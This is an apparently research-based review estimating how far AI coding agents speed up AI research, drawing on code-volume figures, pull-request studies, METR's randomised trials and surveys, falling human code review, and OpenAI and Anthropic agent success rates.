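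Some of the new code is also only slightly useful. Kwa lists examples from METR's own staff, such as building a web interface for watching long agent runs, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If an agent does a task 25 times faster than a person could, the task is still worth requesting if the result is at least 4% as valuable, per hour of work saved, as the code the person would otherwise have written by hand. But a count of lines treats this code the same as more valuable code.

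One version of the model allows for this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming AI speeds up high-stakes work much less. If each kind originally took half the coding time, an eightfold rise in lines means low-stakes coding became about 23 times faster and high-stakes coding only 2.8 times faster. The uplift falls to 2.49, and other plausible splits give 2.33 to 2.66. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08.

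Anthropic also sells products, and code that improves them may be very valuable to the company without speeding up work on the next model. The 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. That is good for customers but probably did little for research.

Nate Rush, also of METR, finds a doubling plausible but thinks the argument relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as verbose and that roughly half of the rest could be of very low value. Dividing 8 by 1.5 and then by 2 gives a 2.67-fold rise and an uplift of 1.63. σ matters more here because 2.67 is far from 7.4, but the uplift stays below 2, ranging from 1.78 at σ = 0.5 to 1.50 at σ = 2.

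| Assumption about the new lines | Rise in equivalent code | Uplift if coding took half the time | Uplift if it took a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as much as the old ones | 8.0x | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 1.83 times as verbose | 4.4x | 2.09 | 1.64 |
| The whole rise up to late 2025 was padding | 3.2x | 1.79 | 1.47 |
| 1.5 times as verbose, and half the rest has no value | 2.7x | 1.63 | 1.39 |

How researchers choose to spend their time is harder to quantify. The model assumes that they divide their hours in whatever way produces the most research. If directing agents is easier or more fun than working out which experiment to run next, they will produce too much code, and the formula will count the excess as progress. Kwa calls the assumption "somewhat dubious" and expects the distortion to grow as the tools improve.

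Changes in who contributes code could skew the average per contributor in either direction. If salespeople have started to write small programs with Claude, they lower the average, and the rise among engineers is more than eightfold. If people who used to contribute a few lines a year have stopped, the average goes up even though nobody is working faster. Kwa thinks a big effect of this kind is unlikely, while Rush is less sure.

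All these estimates also assume that AI helps only with code. If it makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the uncorrected estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22, and the estimate with Rush's correction rises from 1.63 to about 1.86. Kwa settles on 2.5 for coding agents alone. Because so many of the corrections lower the estimate, an overall figure near 2 looks more likely, though either could be right. Anthropic could narrow the range by comparing samples of its own old and new code, but outsiders can't. Even when METR examined the company from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

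### A company that set out to double its output

Better data exist for companies that don't build frontier models. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

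To find out how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. The effect grew with accumulated use, multiplying output by roughly 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and may or may not have come from AI. AI therefore multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

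Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because productive developers may simply use AI more. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller effects for adoption, one of them not statistically significant. Developers in the top quarter of AI use gained about threefold and light users gained nothing, but that could also be because busy developers use AI more.

People may game a public target, for instance by splitting one change into three pull requests. He et al. found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features more than doubled. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study can't show how valuable the added code was.

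By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, yet output had only doubled, which illustrates why the share of AI-written code is a poor guide to speed. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In repositories (code projects) begun since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%, while in older ones the estimate was 12% and the true effect could have been zero. Leading AI companies are young and rewrite much of their research code, so their gains may be closer to the higher figure. Meanwhile, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

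### From lines to releases

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI through to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private.

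They distinguish three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for others to use. The combined effects of all three kinds of tool are as follows.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (1 = before) |
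|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Lines of code, the unit in which Anthropic reports its eightfold rise, grew most and were the worst guide to what developers finally shipped. Verbose code can't fully explain why the increases get smaller closer to release, because they also get smaller among the measures that don't depend on code length.

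This gap would probably be somewhat smaller at an AI company. The averages count casual programmers and professionals equally, and with interactive agents the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. Releases are also an imprecise measure of output, because a team that still publishes one version a month shows no gain even if each version contains twice as much as before. Researchers at Anthropic often write code to run a single experiment, so they may never need to release it.

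App stores have a similar gap. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

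They attribute the shrinking effects to human bottlenecks, because at each stage somebody has to combine, check or polish what the previous stage produced. Fitting a simple model to the autocomplete results gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This is hard to reconcile with Kwa, who infers from the eightfold rise that the elasticity is at least 0.5 at Anthropic. If it were 0.25 and coding made up half the original workload, then by Kwa's equations an eightfold rise in useful code would implausibly require coding to be about 270 times faster and to take up only 1.5% of researchers' time.

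Kwa concludes that code and other research work can't be such strong complements. One could equally conclude that they are, and that much of the eightfold rise isn't useful code. With σ = 0.25 and coding eight times faster, useful code would rise 2.8-fold, close to Rush's guess, and research output would rise about 1.95-fold. The two elasticities don't describe quite the same thing. One concerns how a single researcher divides a day, and the other concerns how work passes along a chain. Demirer and colleagues also call their own model highly stylized. Still, strong complementarity fits the pattern from lines of code to releases, which is another reason to prefer an uplift near 2 over one near 3.

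Whether each new model adds to the gain also matters for a feedback loop. Demirer and colleagues studied the people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits stabilized while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, which suggests that the better model caused the rise. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases. But by the last release, only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

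### Review becomes the bottleneck

Before an engineer merges a change, a colleague normally reads it to look for mistakes and to learn what is in the codebase. The time this takes grows in proportion to the amount of code. Suppose engineers used to spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week on review. Reading eight times as much code with the same care would take 80 hours. On that assumption, an eightfold rise in merged code means that people now spend at most half as much time on each line as they used to, even if they do nothing except review. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck for AI development as a whole if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

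The company with the doubling target produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

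These shares imply that the number of pull requests with human comments still grew about 1.7-fold, but nearly all of the increase came from having more reviewers. While the amount of code tripled, the typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many as before without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author.

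Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organizations. It finds that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the researchers weight the results by contributor. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, so these contributors already worked with less review than most.

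The obvious remedy is to let AI do more of the reviewing. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and interviews suggested that the growing volume of code pushed teams towards it. More developers used AI to draft review comments that a human then handled (39–46%) than let it comment on its own (13–23%). At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat site, claude.ai. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the tool improves on human review alone, but it would still have let most of them through.

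It is still unclear whether lighter human review does harm. At the company that doubled its output, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before or follow AI-written changes with unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Bugs in research code can also be harder to notice than bugs in products, which often cause a crash or a complaint. A bug in an experiment may only produce a plausible wrong number, which gives nobody a reason to undo the change. If researchers then choose their next experiments based on that number, the extra code has slowed them down.

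## How much faster do people work with AI under controlled comparison?

Nobody has a reliable, current measurement of how much faster people work with AI than without it. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A repeat with newer tools pointed to a modest speed-up, but so many developers avoided working without AI that METR no longer trusts the result. Its latest experiment, from November 2026, compares two AI models. The most recent figures comparing work with and without AI are people's own estimates. These range from about 1.4x in a broad survey to about 12x among Anthropic's staff, and they partly measure different things.

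### What random assignment controls for

Suppose a developer uses AI for quick tasks, which take an hour with or without it, and does the hard ones, which take three hours, without AI. Comparing the average times would suggest that AI cuts the time by two thirds, even though it made no difference. Comparing people has a similar problem, because busy or skilled developers may use AI more. Comparing the same person before and after adopting AI mixes in everything else that changed, such as a new project or another year of experience.

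Random assignment breaks these links. If a coin flip decides whether a developer may use AI on a task, hard tasks and tasks done on a bad day end up in both groups about equally often. Any difference in average time is then due to either AI or chance, and a confidence interval shows roughly how much of it could be due to chance.

The researchers also have to decide what counts as a task before randomly assigning it. If the developer describes the task in advance and is timed until it is done, wordier code and split pull requests don't affect the result, though they inflate counts of output. But randomisation applies only to the people and tasks that enter the experiment, and this limit later became METR's main difficulty.

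### Slower in 2025, but feeling faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects with strict standards, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

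Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers reported their own working time, including the time they spent on changes after a colleague's review. The researchers then estimated

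$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

using the developers' forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each task.

The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which means they worked at 0.84x their speed without it. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would be a speed-up of 1.25x, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists a cut of 38%.

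The slowdown is odd because the developers were free to ignore the AI. If they had judged correctly when it would help, being allowed to use it shouldn't have slowed them down. They evidently used it on tasks where it made them slower, and didn't notice.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell for the other ten. The setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects accepted only careful work. Earlier experiments had found gains of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. One task was to write a very basic web server that passed automatic tests, and the models had probably seen many such programs in training. The 2025 trial therefore did not show that AI slowed down developers in general. Its speed estimate is now mostly of historical interest because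 the models are so old. The gap between felt and measured speed may well remain, since nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The design was much the same, but METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150. The raw results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest some improvement.

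| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Same result as a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both new intervals include zero effect. More tasks would narrow them, but METR called the data unreliable because of the people and tasks missing from it, not because of the intervals' width.

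Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. They are probably the people whom AI helps most. The pay cut to $50 an hour likely made this worse, since it compensated them less for giving up a tool they rely on. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

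Even a small amount of withheld work can hide much of the gain. Imagine that AI makes four fifths of a developer's work 1.1 times as fast and the remaining fifth five times as fast, measuring the shares in hours of work without AI. The whole job then becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.8/1.1 + 0.2/5} \approx 1.3$$

times as fast. If the developer submits only the first kind of task, the trial will measure 1.1x, however many tasks it includes.

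Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on something else for 40 minutes, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The first task took either 10 or 50 minutes, depending on how the developer counts. Several other problems seemed less severe to METR. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed between the two conditions, and some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, including one who finished none of those tasks.

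METR concludes that its raw estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. It thinks AI was likely helping them more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes somewhat further, saying the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". At least one possible bias would instead inflate the estimates. People who have used agents for a year may be out of practice at working by hand, which one participant compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If so, they work more slowly without AI than they did before AI, and the comparison overstates how much AI has sped up their work since then.

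### One model against another

A different design avoids most of these problems by letting everyone use AI. METR used it in a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from early 2026 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, shortening the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new examples.

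Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either speeds people up compared with working without AI. Fable 5's speed-up over no AI on this task would be 1.8x if Opus 4.6 gave no advantage, and 2.7x if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast.

Participants never had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing, and they could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best. The script's running time measures the result clearly, leaving less room for hidden differences in quality. However, this design randomises people instead of tasks. In the earlier trials, each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. Here, a few unusually good engineers in one group could shift the result, and ruling that out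 takes many more participants. METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports.

A single task also can't represent research as a whole. Every attempt to make a script run faster gets a score, as in the kernel work at OpenAI and Google, but choosing an experiment or interpreting a strange result doesn't produce one. Comparing successive models is still useful for studying a feedback loop, and on this task the newer model clearly sped up the work more than the older one.

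Evidence from everyday work is less encouraging. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated the interruption as a natural experiment. The rate at which developers merged code barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article on Hua's paper. The article also reports that five model upgrades during 2026 did not reliably raise the rate, and that adopting a coding agent in the first place made far more difference.

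This result is consistent with METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the gap METR measured. Merged code also depends on review and on how much work people have planned, and neither changes much in two weeks. Together, the results suggest that a better model can nearly halve the time a well-defined task takes without much immediate effect on a developer's total output.

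### What people say about their own work

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about speed, meaning how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and about value, meaning how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers. The median answer for speed was 3x. For value, METR worded the question in three ways:

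- how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement;
- what fraction of the value would have been left without AI.

The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected higher answers to the question about copies than to the one about months, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. It found no clear sign of this, so respondents may not have thought carefully about the exact wording.

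The same respondents put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3x, in the same period that METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial covered other people and an unusually hard setting, so the respondents may still have been right, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with their estimate of 2x for March 2026. If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in the trial did, the true value would be about 1.3x. Nobody knows whether that factor still applies. Surveys generally give higher figures than experiments, but the surveys are also more recent and cover better models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is exaggeration.

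METR examined the seven respondents who claimed gains in value of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. They know the 2025 trial well, which may make them better judges but may also have led them to overcorrect. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who answer a long survey about AI tools probably have stronger views on them than most.

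Anthropic's staff report larger gains. When the company asked 16 of them about Claude Opus 4.6, the median gain was 100%, or 2x, and individual answers ranged from 30% to 700%. In Anthropic's March 2026 Slack poll of 130 research staff, the geometric mean was about 4x with Mythos Preview, its newest model at the time. By November, staff were informally reporting about 12x from internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Because the first figure comes from only 16 people and the last from informal remarks, the apparent sixfold growth within a year is unreliable as a rate, even if the direction is right.

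### One gain, three numbers

Much of the disagreement between these figures may come from the wording of the question. AI changes which tasks people do as well as how fast they do them, so people's answers depend on which tasks they have in mind. METR (2026) separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people would have done without it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth once they have rearranged it to make good use of AI.

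Suppose an engineer without AI spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. With AI, the old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. Without AI, the new tasks would take twelve hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5x. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x. The uplift in value always falls between the other two uplifts as long as people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task.

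The square root is also the formula Kwa uses to convert code output into researcher uplift when half the time goes to coding. The three measures move further apart as AI gets faster. METR does the calculation for pull requests that become five times as fast, and the last two rows of the table extend it to match the answers from Anthropic's staff.

| How much faster AI makes coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
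|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 7x | 1.75x | 2.65x | 4x |
| 23x | 1.92x | 4.80x | 12x |

An employee in the third row could truthfully report a gain of 1.75x, 2.65x or 4x. Uplift on old tasks can never reach 2x here, because half of the old work gets no faster. But people keep adding work they would never have done by hand, so uplift on new tasks has no upper limit. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because they take so little time with AI. For example, a researcher might spend a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI made no difference to the rest of the week, the uplift on new tasks would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if the website was of little use.

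METR guesses that Anthropic's staff are answering the question about new tasks, since people naturally look back at last week's work and imagine doing it without AI. If so, a poll result of 4x would correspond to about 2.65x in value, or about 2.15x if only a third of the work had been coding. The survey of 349 workers fits this relationship between speed and value reasonably well. Respondents reported a median of 3x for speed, which would imply 2.24x for value in the table, and they reported 1.4x to 2x for value.

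The same problem affects estimates from records of people's work. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff from January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time actually spent, these estimates implied time savings of 1.5x to 13x per person. The staff chose which tasks to give to the agent, so the results provide little information about work that AI can't do, and some of the tasks would never have been worth doing by hand. The researcher who did the analysis treats the results as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

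Randomised trials don't fully avoid this problem either. The developers in METR's trial chose their own tasks without knowing whether they would be allowed to use AI on them, so their lists probably fell somewhere between the mix they would have chosen without AI and the mix they would have chosen with it.

### How plausible is 4x?

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the 4x poll result is very unlikely to be right if it refers to researcher uplift across all work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt guesses that the uplift is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for engineering work alone, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, but admits that this is imprecise. Greenblatt thinks those who have considered the matter in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

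Part of the argument concerns what 4x would imply. Research also needs compute for experiments, so Greenblatt assumes that progress in algorithms grows with the 0.55th power of researchers' speed. A fourfold speed-up then makes that progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of overall progress, and larger training runs for the rest. This gives

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

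times the previous pace. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would put the result anywhere between 1.3 and 2.1. By the same formula, an uplift of 1.55x makes progress only about 18% faster.

Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what the poll found, while Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3x. Greenblatt suspects that the poll mostly captured a general impression, in which case a poll result of 40x might be needed. Anthropic had not published the exact question or how long people spent on it. The company later said it thought the true figure was somewhat lower than 4x, but did not say by how much.

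The argument from consequences is weaker for Anthropic's later models. Cotra reports that METR's October assessment of the company found capabilities improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and estimates that this would require an uplift, in the strict sense, of around 10x by now. That is close to the 12x that staff describe. But if staff are thinking of how long their present tasks would take by hand, the arithmetic in the table converts their 12x to an uplift in value of about 4.8x, which is further from Cotra's estimate.

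## How much of AI research can AI do?

AI agents can now do much of the practical work of AI research, but there is little evidence that they can make good choices about what to work on. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Agents do best when a program can score each attempt, and much worse when nothing provides a score. Three recent models did no better than chance at picking the better of two research proposals.

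### What the work consists of

The six phases into which OpenAI sorts its agents' work come from a taxonomy by Epoch AI, inspired by O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying jobs of every kind. They are:

- deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources;
- designing, which covers research ideas and engineering specifications;
- building code and datasets;
- running training, evaluations, hardware and serving;
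- analysing experiments, models, their use after release, and work from outside the company;
- communicating findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Agents wrote more tokens in every phase in August 2026 than in January. Planning's small share of the total is hard to interpret, because token counts show where agents write most but very little about how much they influence decisions. A program can run to thousands of tokens, while one sentence of advice to drop a project can change months of work.

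Anthropic has an index that comes closest to measuring AI's share of the work directly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. A person still wrote the broad prompt, so the 26% includes little of the work of deciding what to do.

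### Use is doubling every month

The median researcher at OpenAI used about $600 of inference a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, both at list prices. That is two doublings in roughly two months, which agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI reported earlier that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. This growth can't go on for long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher's use to almost $10 million a day.

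Usage is also very uneven. In August the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest use in the November figures was $23,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Agents' running time has grown more slowly than spending. From mid-August to October, average running time rose from 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays per human workday to 5.7 per researcher, or about 1.8-fold, while median spending rose fourfold. Agents may be using more tokens per hour or more expensive models, but the difference could also come from comparing an average with a median. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

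OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. That would make six people with agents worth as much as ten without them, or about 1.67 times as much per person. The actual gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the tenth member of a team usually adds less than the first. Technical workers gave METR similar estimates, of 1.4x to 2x, for how much AI increases the value of their work.

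### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to assess the agents' work. For each task, the classifier estimates how long a person would have needed, looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded, and records whether the researcher had to intervene. OpenAI described this method in September. According to The Rundown AI, it published the following rates in November for work that agents finished without intervention.

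| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September method drops any task whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and the charts omit points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If 40 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and the agents succeeded on 46% of the other 60, there would be about 28 known successes, and the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The missing tasks also aren't a random sample. It's usually clear whether a bug fix worked, but it may take months to learn whether an agent drew the right lesson from an experiment.

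The rates also depend on the estimates of task length. If the classifier estimates that a one-hour task would take a person 2.5 hours, an easy success goes in the first row of the table.

OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate to them could both explain the rise in the success rate. An invented example shows how large the effect of delegation could be. In March, 10% of delegated tasks are monitoring, at which agents succeed 65% of the time, and 90% are difficult coding, at which they succeed 18% of the time, for an overall rate of 23%. By October, the success rates have improved to 79% and 25%, and monitoring makes up 40% of the tasks, so the overall rate is 47%. With the March mix it would have been only 30%, so about two thirds of the rise in this example came from delegating different work.

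The success rate can also understate how much agents have improved, because researchers who trust their agents more give them harder problems. OpenAI has seen its researchers delegate more high-level and longer tasks over time, along with more monitoring. The company could account for this change by publishing success rates for each kind of task in both months, weighted by the March mix.

The table also shows agents succeeding at long tasks more often than their results on shorter ones would suggest. If a six-hour task were just two three-hour tasks in a row, an agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks should succeed at about 0.46², or 21%, of six-hour ones. The actual rate for longer tasks is 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. Agents may be recovering from some of their mistakes, or researchers may delegate a long task only if it looks especially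 suitable. In either case, length is a fairly poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

Still, a doubling from 23% to 46% could have a large practical effect because it may cross the point where delegation starts to pay. Say a task takes three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher then has to do the task alone, the expected time in hours at success rate p is

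$$0.75 + 3(1-p).$$

At a 23% success rate, the expected time is 3.06 hours, slightly longer than without an agent. At 46% it is 2.37 hours, a speed-up of 1.27x, and at 79% it is 1.38 hours, a speed-up of 2.2x. Under these assumptions, the agent has to succeed more than a quarter of the time to save any time.

In practice, a researcher can often rescue a failing attempt. Over the six months to September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one intervention. This helps explain why the company could announce an "automated research intern" that month. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows plenty of steering and doesn't specify a success rate. Without help, the system would usually fail to complete a day's work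 satisfactorily.

AI models appear much more capable on benchmarks than on real work. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. Half a year later, OpenAI's agents still succeeded less than 50% of the time on real tasks of two to four hours. Benchmark tasks must include complete instructions and a way to check the answer, while real requests often require knowledge of the codebase and of recent conversations with colleagues. The two measures also use different models and different judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that these capabilities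 are getting harder to measure.

### Building and running

In the November instalment of OpenAI's report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, the clearest example of uneven ability comes from engineering. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks in writing inference code. Monitoring mostly means watching for known signs of trouble. Inference code has to be correct and very fast on many chips at once, and a mistake in one part can show up in another. Agents can still contribute a lot to inference code with help or repeated attempts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with OpenAI's production kernels.

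Agents also help keep experiments running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The company presumably chose one of its better examples, but even occasional successes are valuable because faults like this leave expensive chips idle.

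Anthropic reports success rates for Claude that look far higher than OpenAI's figures, but they can't be used to tell whose agents are better, because OpenAI groups tasks by length and Anthropic groups them by how open-ended they are. On the most open-ended tasks in Claude Code, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

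Anthropic also tests every new model on the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up over the starting code. In April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to 4x.

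Anthropic warns against reading this result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. For comparison, when AlphaEvolve rewrote a kernel that Google's engineers had already optimised, Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The test does show that successive models got much better at the same task. The comparison with people is less exact, because 4x is what a person reaches in a working day or less, and someone with a month could presumably go further.

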